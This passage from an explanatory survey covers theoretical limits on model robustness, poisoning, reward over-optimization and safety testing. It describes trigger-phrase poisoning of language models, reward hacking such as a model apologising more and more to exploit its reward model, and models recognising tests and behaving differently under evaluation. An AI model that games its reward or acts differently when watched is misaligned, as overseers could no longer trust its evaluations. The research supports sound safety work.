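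The Lipschitz constant also reflects only the steepest slope, which may be far from any real input. Suppose the two classes are 1 apart, and the score jumps from −1 to 1 within a distance of 0.001 halfway between them. The constant is 2,000, yet no change smaller than 0.499 affects any answer. A large constant therefore does not by itself prove low robust accuracy. Flipping a score of s takes a change of at least |s|/L, so a small constant can prove high robust accuracy. The ball verifier is based on the same reasoning.

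von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore measure class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. They prove that if a classifier fits its training data clearly better than any classifier of its kind can do on new data, its stability is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)). For 3,072 dimensions, this is 0.018 at p = n and 1 at p = nd.

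This result requires mild conditions on the shape of the regions that receive each answer. Without these conditions, the proven limit is p/(n√d), which permits a stability of 1 at p = n√d. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.8 million parameters instead of 154 million.

To test the predictions, they trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of its training examples. They then attacked each input with larger and larger changes until the answer flipped. Stability rose with width, in line with the law, and then levelled off. The experiments do not confirm the predicted rate, and a better attack might flip answers with smaller changes. The fully connected networks also classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly.

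Peter also extends the original law to cases such as models with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another. He cites earlier work by Bombari and colleagues, who found that one kind of model is non-robust at every size. Having enough parameters is therefore necessary but not sufficient for smooth fitting.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a partial connection for squared error. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the training error is 0.09 and the Lipschitz constant is 1. An attacker who can change inputs by up to 0.1 can move each prediction by at most 0.1, so the training error under attack is at most (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16. On new data, the error is at least 0.25 even without an attack, because no model can predict the noise. The error under attack is therefore at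 least 0.09 higher on new data than on the training data.

This gap comes from ordinary overfitting. Without an attack, it would be at least 0.16, and the guaranteed gap shrinks as the Lipschitz constant grows. The result does not show that steeper models have lower robust accuracy.

### Whether accuracy conflicts with robustness

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues argued that a classifier may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of, say, 0.03 times the label. With 10,000 weak features, the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the means of all the weak features while hardly affecting the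 strong one.

1. After the attack, the weak features of a positive example have the distribution that negative examples normally have. Only the strong feature still favours the true label.
2. Any combination of features is then at most 95/5 = 19 times as common among attacked positive examples as among ordinary negative ones.
3. The classifier therefore answers "positive" for attacked positive examples at most 19 times as often as it does for ordinary negative ones, where that answer is wrong. The same holds with the classes swapped.
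4. A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99% thus has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar conflict for normally distributed data. An attacker can erase any feature whose mean is below the limit on the size of its changes, so the best classifier depends on that limit. If the set of allowed changes has the same shape as the spread of the data, one classifier is best for every size limit and the conflict disappears.

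Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes are too well separated for such a conflict to be inevitable. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, while the usual attack changes pixels by at most 8/255, or 0.031. If all images of different classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image makes no errors, even on images changed by up to r, so it is both accurate and robust.

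Their argument shows that the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' example need not occur in image data. But a developer knows only the training images, and the example of two identical distributions shows that samples can be far apart even when the classes overlap completely. Separation also doesn't provide a way to learn the right boundary from a limited number of images.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255, the highest published figure at the time. The same model was about 94% accurate on unaltered images, compared with more than 99% for the best ordinary classifiers. Bartoldson's team estimated that people would classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because some altered images no longer show their original class. If that estimate is right, around 16 percentage points of the model's shortfall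 are not due to overlapping classes.

### Malicious training examples

An attacker who can add training examples doesn't need to alter any inputs later. In the 1980s, Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied a learner whose training examples are each malicious with probability η. An adversary chooses both the input and the label of a malicious example. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on one kind of input, u, and agree on all others.

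1. Let e be the share of real inputs that are u. Honest examples of u, with the correct label, then make up a share (1 − η)e of the training data.
2. The adversary uses every malicious example to show u with the wrong label. These make up a share η.
3. If (1 − η)e = η, both labels are equally common for u, whichever rule is true. The training data have the same distribution in both cases.
4. The learner can therefore only guess the answer for u. If it guesses wrong, its error rate is e = η/(1 − η).

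If 1% of the training examples are malicious, the learner's unavoidable error is 1.01%. It rises to 11.1% when 10% are malicious and to 50% when a third are. Random mistakes do less damage. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the correct label for an input is still nine times as common as the wrong one, so a learner with enough data can tell which is correct.

Given enough data, a learner can match the bound by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The true rule disagrees with at most a share η of the examples, so the chosen rule does too. If the chosen rule has error rate e, its errors on honest examples alone make up a share (1 − η)e of the data. This share can't exceed η, so e is at most η/(1 − η). Finding this rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

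Malicious data can make up a small share of a training set but a large share of the data on a particular topic. If a fact appears in three honest documents, an attacker needs only three false ones to balance the evidence. The rare examples that an accurate model has to memorize are therefore especially easy to corrupt.

An attacker supplies all the training evidence about a phrase that never occurs in clean text. In a 2025 experiment, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a chosen trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

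### Honest participants who differ

In federated learning, where participants send updates instead of raw data, the server can try to discard unusual updates. This works poorly if honest participants also differ. Suppose ten participants each report a number, and the server must estimate the average of the honest reports, given that at most two participants are corrupt. Eight report 0 and two report 1.

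The two who reported 1 may be corrupt, in which case the honest average is 0. Or two of those who reported 0 may be corrupt, and the average of the other eight is 0.25. The server sees the same reports in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. With n participants, f of them corrupt, the same argument gives a minimum worst-case error of

(s/2) × √(f/(n − 2f)),

where s is the standard deviation of the honest reports.

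The server can come within a factor of two of this limit by dropping the f highest and f lowest reports and averaging the rest. This trimmed mean lies between the average of the honest reports without their f highest and the average without their f lowest. Each of these differs from the full honest average by at most s × √(f/(n − 2f)). With 1,000 participants of whom 10 are corrupt, the trimmed mean is off by at most about 10% of s, and no method can guarantee an error below 5% of s. If all honest participants report the same number, s is zero and the trimmed mean is exact.

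The server can apply the method to each model parameter separately. In 2022, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a similar lower bound for complete training runs. The unavoidable error grows with the share of corrupt participants and with the differences between honest ones.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that language data is likely to differ greatly between people. People complete phrases such as "my name is" or "vaccines are" differently, and more data from each person does not remove this disagreement. Even people with identical habits send different updates if each has only a few examples. If one example's gradient (the direction in which it would change the model) has noise σ in each of d parameters, the average over m examples is typically σ√(d/m) away from its true value. With a billion parameters and 100 examples,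 this is about 3,200σ. Honest updates vary by about that distance in random directions, and a corrupt participant can send an update of similar length in a harmful direction.

### The case against secure large models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use lower bounds on estimation error to argue that no one can build a highly accurate large model with strong guarantees of both privacy and resistance to poisoning. They reason that large models depend on text from very different people, some of whom are malicious. Because training repeatedly averages gradients computed from this text, they think secure training is unlikely to be easier than securely estimating an average. The known lower bounds on error for that task rise with the number of parameters and the differences between people.

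The link between training and averaging is plausible but unproven. Very different parameters can produce the same predictions, so a model may be accurate even if its parameters are far from those that exact averages would have produced. The privately fine-tuned RoBERTa from the previous section was useful despite having more than 100 million parameters, so a large number of parameters does not by itself rule out private training, at least when the privacy guarantee does not cover pretraining.

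The effect of dimension on poisoning also depends on the number of participants. For data that vary by at most σ in every direction, some algorithms have an error on the order of √η × σ when a share η of the data is corrupt, regardless of dimension. But the number of participants they need grows in proportion to the dimension. Few training projects would have enough participants for a model with a billion parameters, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues' concern remains reasonable in practice.

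El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their argument that developers must use unverified text on an estimate of how much text exists. They put English Wikipedia at 4 billion words and all books at about 10^13 words, and calculate that a billion people writing 300 words a day produce 10^15 words in a decade. But a developer doesn't need all of that text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is close to the estimate for all books. A model of that size could in principle learn from vetted text alone, if someone could obtain and check it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since they regard many books as unreliable too.

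Their case is strongest for worst-case guarantees on rare or disputed content, where honest evidence is scarce and a few malicious documents can outweigh it. It is weaker for common facts and skills, which many independent sources support. They also criticise the standard privacy guarantees because, as the previous section described, information about one person can appear in several records. On these grounds they call for a moratorium on what they see as the rushed deployment of large models.

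## Tuning a model on an imperfect reward

Attackers look for inputs that a model gets wrong. Tuning a language model to score well on another model's judgment can produce inputs that the judging model gets wrong, even without an attacker. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any reply. The developer then trains the language model to increase its replies' scores minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The developer includes the penalty because the reward model learned from replies like the starting model's and may misjudge very different ones.

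### The square-root limit

Let K be the KL divergence from the tuned model to the starting model, in nats. The Donsker-Varadhan formula states that for any function f of the reply,

average of f under the tuned model ≤ K + ln(average of e^f under the starting model).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this formula to put an upper bound on the gain in reward. Suppose the starting model's rewards r have mean μ and Gaussian-like tails with spread σ, meaning that the average of e^(t(r − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t.

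1. Choose f = t(r − μ) for some positive t. The left side is then t times the gain in average reward.
2. The logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
3. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Doubling the highest possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence, whatever the training algorithm. The bound is tight for normally distributed rewards, because shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by g produces a divergence of exactly g²/(2σ²) nats.

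In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for the reward gained by the model that best balances reward and penalty. The gain equals the penalty's weight times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the tuned and original models. They write that this disproves the square-root scaling, but the upper bound still holds, and the two formulas agree when rewards are normally distributed.

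### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the reward without any training, by sampling n replies from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. If we rank all possible replies from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), an ordinary reply is equally likely to have any rank u, whereas the best of n has density n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this density over best-of-n replies is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is the KL divergence from the starting model if no two replies tie. Mroueh proves that this formula is an upper limit on the divergence under weaker conditions.

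For n = 16, K is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, so the gain is at most 1.92σ. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77σ above the mean, close to this limit. For n = 1,000, the limit is 3.44σ and the average gain for a normal distribution is 3.24σ, so taking about 60 times as many samples less than doubles the gain.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each divergence for two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and giving safe replies. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved much less reward for the same divergence. The models were small (one and seven billion parameters). The comparison uses the learned reward, so it does not show which method gives better replies.

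### The same limit applied to harm

The divergence budget also limits how much more often the tuned model can give a harmful reply. If each harmful reply scores 1 and every other reply scores 0, the expected score is the probability of harm. A score between 0 and 1 has Gaussian-like tails with σ = 1/2, so tuning can raise that probability by at most √(K/2), which is Pinsker's inequality again.

For rare events, the data-processing inequality gives a stricter limit. Reducing each reply to "harmful" or "harmless" cannot increase the divergence, so the two probabilities of harm, treated as two biased coins, can differ by at most K nats. If the starting model produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 times, the limits are:

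| Budget K (nats) | Largest rise by √(K/2) | Highest probability of harm by the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 13% |
| 1.84 | 96 points | 36% |
| 6.91 | No limit | 100% |

If tuning makes a model always produce a harmful event that originally had probability q, the tuned model's divergence from the original is at least ln(1/q). The divergence budget is therefore useful only if it is well below that number. Small changes to each token can add up to more than ln(1/q) over a reply. A shift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens. Developers also usually average divergence over prompts, so a budget of 0.02 nats permits a shift of 2 nats on one prompt in 100.

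Best-of-n sampling limits the probability of harm much more tightly than its KL divergence alone implies. The chosen reply can be harmful only if at least one of the n samples is, so the probability of harm is at most n times that of a single sample. For n = 16, the limit in this example is 1.6%, whereas an arbitrary model with the same divergence could reach 36%.

### When errors in the reward are harmless

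So far the reward has been the reward model's score. Suppose this score is the sum of a reply's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and best-of-16 raises the average score by 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation, so true quality rises by half of this amount, 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model.

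More optimization never reduces true quality in this example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed (extreme values are at least exponentially rare), and quality has no upper limit, then the best model's average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

### The heavy-tail counterexample

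This guarantee no longer holds when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, even if the KL budget is small. For example, the reward model might occasionally give scores that are far too high, so that the starting model's replies score above t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1.

1. Only one reply in a trillion scores above 10,000. Such replies score 15,000 on average.
2. A tuned model produces them once in 1,000 replies and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average score rises by about 15.
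3. The divergence is about 0.001 × (ln 10⁹ − 1), or 0.02 nats.
4. If true quality has Gaussian-like tails, the square-root limit still applies to it. At 0.02 nats, it can rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in 100,000, the score rises by 15 again, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats and quality can rise by at most 0.024 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence while its quality is essentially no better than the starting model's.

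The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense produced text so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Their positive result requires both light tails and errors that are independent of quality, and they doubt that errors are independent in practice.

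### Measured over-optimization

Experiments had already shown true quality falling under optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized replies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. This "gold" score first rose and then fell. With d = √K, it followed

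- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. They fitted the first formula to data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. According to this formula, the entire gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak. If the peak were at 16 samples, that would be at about 4,200.

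Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because they only make the gain smaller. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but not beyond a certain length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies, so the language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

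Direct alignment methods train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that collecting new comparisons during training helps, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests why. Under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of new feedback add βd × ln k to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

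### Preference data and the divergence budget

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. They assume that every possible reply has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and that each reply is relevant to a new prompt with probability p. With M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

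σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the square-root limit. The second follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about any other reply, so even a method that uses the data perfectly can only find the best of these relevant replies.

For p = 1/1,000 and 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 6.4 and the gain is at most 3.58σ. Increasing the budget beyond 6.4 nats does not raise this limit. With 30,000 comparisons, the limit is 2.87σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a selection rule that reach the bound up to a constant factor.

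The proof assumes independent rewards, which rules out a reward model that can judge replies it has never seen. Real reward models can do this, so the formula is not a proven ceiling for them. Aouad and colleagues' experiments depend on such generalisation, because they tested reward models on 128 prompts not in the training data. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score roughly followed a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence for √(ln M) specifically.

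### Divergences that penalise rare extremes

KL divergence stays small in the heavy-tailed example because it averages the log-ratio, and the logarithm of a huge ratio is still modest. The chi-square divergence depends on the squared ratio and is about a million for the same model. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gain in score is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of the chi-square divergence. Capping the divergence at 0.04 therefore limits the gain to 0.2 standard deviations. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots that plan with learned rewards, credits Huang and colleagues with showing that a chi-square penalty gives guarantees that KL cannot.

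Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove similar limits for Rényi divergences, a family that includes a logarithmic version of chi-square, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. To test these limits, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued, but with Rényi penalties it usually levelled off. They found the same contrast when they trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that an unmodified reward model scored highly.

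These stress tests used small language models, with a second reward model in place of human judgment. The penalties also had the same weight, so a Rényi penalty of order 2 or more was at least as strict as the KL penalty. Some of the added stability may therefore come from stronger regularisation rather than better treatment of extremes. The theorems limit how far the learned score can rise, but they don't guarantee that true quality rises with it.

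### What a designer can set

The developer first has to choose a divergence budget. In Aouad and colleagues' model, this budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Nobody knows p for a real system, so the developer has to find the peak by testing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with human judgments not used in training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. A KL penalty can also limit useful changes. In *iADD* (2026), one reduced the exploitation of reward errors in an image generator, but another method achieved better results without a KL penalty.

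In best-of-n sampling, the developer chooses n, the number of samples. The method makes a harmful reply at most n times as likely, so a small n keeps this limit useful. A small n also gives up little reward, because reward grows slowly with n. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million, 16 samples raise it to at most 16 in a million, and 1,000 samples to at most one in 1,000.

The developer can also cap the reward, which Kwa and colleagues suggest as a way to prevent the heavy-tailed failure. If no reply can score above 5, giving extreme replies once in 1,000 times adds at most about 0.005 to the average. The cap has to apply to each reply's score. If the developer caps only the average, a few extremely high scores can still raise it to the maximum, and the KL penalty then favours a model that otherwise barely differs from the starting one. Capping each score does not fix errors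 below the cap, such as a moderate bonus for every apology.

Averaging several reward models can reduce such errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n bounded reward models, the loss of true reward shrinks like 1/√n if the models' errors are independent and average to zero. Averaging does not remove errors the models share, such as a bias towards apologies that they all learned from the same annotators.

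## What testing can establish about a model

Before releasing a tuned model, a developer tests it on a limited number of inputs. How far the results apply to users' later requests is a statistical question with some exact answers. Similar limits apply when an auditor checks whether a model benefits every group of people, or when a teacher tries to find out whether a model wrote an essay.

### Failures too rare to appear

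Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and an evaluator tests it on n independent requests from the same source without seeing a failure.

1. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n.
2. The evaluator rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this value is about 3/n.

A test of n trials with no failures therefore supports a failure rate below 3/n at 95% confidence. This means that the test would pass a model with a higher failure rate less than 5% of the time, not that this particular model has a 95% probability of being safe. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 as the exact number of trials needed for a limit of one in 1,000. A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. With a failure rate of one in a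 million, a model that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day.

Any rule that always approves a flawless model needs about 3/p trials to keep its chance of approving a model with failure rate p below 5%, and no further analysis of the same results can reduce that number. The two models produce identical results until a failure appears, so after n trials the rule approves the flawed model with probability at least (1 − p)^n.

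If one failure appears, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Testing for many kinds of failure also takes more trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes this problem in reliability engineering, where inspectors monitor many components that have never failed. If each of 100 kinds of failure has its own test, a simple way to make all the limits hold at once is to allow each limit a 0.05% chance of error. Each test then needs about 7.6/p trials instead of 3/p.

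### The weight of a clean record

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a test with no failures should change someone's beliefs about a model. Suppose the model fails on either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence against it. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.07. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is half of it.

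Kaur also concludes that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In a test of 520 prompts to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, a clean record provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure provides 2.8. But a model with the 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. Both results are evidence of safety, so the comparison does not show that a clean record outweighs evidence of danger.

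Targeted attacks can be far more informative than a fixed list of prompts. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. About 4,400 prompts with no misbehavior would provide the same evidence if unsafe models misbehave on one prompt in 1,000 and safe models on one in 2,000. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

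Kaur chose these success rates for illustration. A real evaluator would have to know how often the attack works on unsafe models. One could measure this on models with a deliberately planted flaw, but only by assuming that real flaws are as easy to find. (Privacy auditors have the same problem when their attacks fail.)

### Breaking a dangerous task into steps

Evaluators who know how a failure would happen can often use far fewer trials. For example, an AI agent that sets up its own servers without permission has to complete several steps in order. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the agent just before it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what these tests establish. In one example, the agent attempts each of a task's four steps ten times and fails every time.

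1. If every step has success probability p, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)^40. At 97.5% confidence, p is at most 8.8%. Equal probabilities are the worst case for this record.
2. An uninterrupted run through all four steps succeeds with probability at most 0.088^4, or 0.006%.
3. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, B attempts at individual steps leave room for at most B − 3 such runs. The chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
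4. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. The 1% limit then holds for only 10 attempts.

Without this structure, an evaluator would need about 370 runs of the whole task, all of them failures, just to show that a single run has less than a 1% chance of success.

The calculation assumes that the agent cannot skip a step, and that no attempt in deployment is more likely to succeed than in the tests, whatever happened before it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests do not check whether this holds in deployment. Suppose a leaked password lets the agent complete every step in 10% of cases, and otherwise the agent always fails. Each step then succeeds 10% of the time when tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives 1% for two steps in a row, but the true rate is 10%.

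### Extrapolation and access to internals

Another approach assumes that very rare risks follow the pattern of more common ones. Researchers estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each test request. They then estimate the highest risk among many more requests using extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict record floods from ordinary ones. If one request in 10,000 carries a risk above some threshold, there is a 63% chance that 10,000 new requests will include at least one such request.

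*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested such forecasts on 7,725 requests, made by paraphrasing 309 originals. It used 30% of them to predict the risk in the other 70%, a set only 2.3 times as large. A deployed model may receive millions of times as many requests as its developer tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also extrapolates from a smaller set of requests to a larger one, and assumes that future requests differ from the test requests only in number.

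Evaluators with access to the model itself have other ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two of them on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, tests them more often than they would normally occur, and gives each result less weight to compensate. If the search misses one kind of triggering input, the estimate will usually be too low. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the scores that the model computes for each possible next token, then calculates how often the rare token would score highest. Both methods outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling performed best. However, both need an exact definition of the input distribution, which no developer has for real users.

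*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method splits the model's internal activation for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs yield 100 million combinations. This assumes the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and that dependence biases the estimate.

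### When deployment differs from the test

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. The failure rate in deployment can be higher than in testing by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions of requests. Suppose 1% of users' requests are of a kind that the test never included. After 3 million trials with no failures, the failure rate in deployment could still be about 1%, 10,000 times the upper bound for the kind that was tested.

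The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. If it recognises 90% of test requests and never fails on those, only the other 10% provide evidence about its failure rate in use. Three million trials without a failure then support, at best, an upper limit of one in 100,000 on that rate. If it recognises every test request, the trials support no limit.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The researchers scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve. Apart from ties, this is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5,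 and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, had the highest score.

These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. They do not show that models think about being tested unprompted or change their behaviour because of it. The transcripts' writing style also affected the results, since all the models in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. A separate study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), found that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six models it examined.

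Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

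### Personal data and the number of groups

Some properties are hard to test even when test data perfectly match deployment data. In his Harvard doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Limits of Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Monteiro Paes (2025) defines an epistemic limit as a case where nobody can prove that a model has some property. He derives such limits for three questions: whether using personal data improves predictions for every group, whether a model works equally well for all groups, and whether one model is better than another on average.

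Hospitals may ask for details such as age and race because these details make predictions more accurate overall, but predictions for some groups can become less accurate. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will stay longer than three days. In a test on 13,337 patients, adding age and race raised accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. Among the 696 nonwhite patients aged 18 to 45, accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

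Suppose an auditor has N records from d equally large groups and wants to verify that accuracy improves by at least ε for every group. The argument from two similar situations gives a lower bound on the auditor's error rate.

1. In one situation, every group gains ε. In the other, a single group, picked at random, gains nothing and the rest gain ε.
2. The situations differ only in that group's m = N/d records, and the auditor does not know which group it is. A privacy attacker who does not know which training step used a record is in the same position, so the same chi-square calculation applies. If one record has a divergence of c, the total is ((1 + c)^m − 1)/d.
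3. The auditor's average error rate is therefore at least 1/2 − (1/4) × √(((1 + c)^m − 1)/d).

In the hardest case for a right-or-wrong prediction, c is about ε². Each additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves the number of people in each. For a gain of one percentage point, the formula gives:

| Records | Yes/no attributes | People per group | Minimum average error |
|---|---|---|---|
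| 50,000 | 2 | 12,500 | 30% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 6,250 | 42% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 3,125 | 46% |
| 8 billion | 16 | 122,070 | 6% |
| 8 billion | 17 | 61,035 | 49% |

With 17 attributes, an auditor with a record for every person on Earth could do little better than guess at random. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) had put the threshold at 19 attributes. Its formula gives a minimum error of 97% there. But the error is an average of two error rates, and random guessing achieves 50%, so the minimum cannot be higher than that. The bound from Cornelis and colleagues never exceeds 50%.

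The hardest case is extreme because the models with and without personal data must disagree about every person. If they disagree about only 10% of people, each record is about ten times as informative. With 8 billion records, the jump to 49% then comes at 20 attributes instead of 17, so even this large gain in information delays the jump by only three attributes.

For the hospital model, Cornelis and colleagues calculate that any test for a gain of 0.2 points in every group has an error rate above 40%. When the model predicts the length of stay as a number, the minimum error rate for the same kind of test is below 5%, so the theorem does not rule out a reliable audit. An auditor can also look for larger effects or examine a few groups chosen in advance. Monteiro Paes uses the limit to help developers decide which personal attributes to include.

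His limit on comparing models has a similar basis. Suppose a new model is either 0.1 percentage points more accurate than an old one or equally accurate, and the two disagree on 5% of questions. If we treat the differences in score as normally distributed, the first section's formula gives an average error of at least 25% in deciding which case is true, for any test with up to 50,000 questions. Many models can therefore be indistinguishable from the best one. Statisticians call these models a Rashomon set, and models in the set may give the same person different predictions. Monteiro Paes argues that this makes it necessary to explain predictions. The limit shows that data may not determine which model to use, but a patient who receives an explanation of one model's prediction still doesn't know whether an equally good model would predict the same thing.

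### Detecting machine-written text

Tests that distinguish machine writing from human writing depend on how much the two differ. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues used the total variation distance between them to derive a limit on the performance of any detector.

1. A detector's true positive rate is at most its false positive rate plus TV, and never above 1.
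2. On a graph of the two rates, this ceiling rises from TV at a false positive rate of 0 to 1 at a false positive rate of 1 − TV. It then stays at 1.
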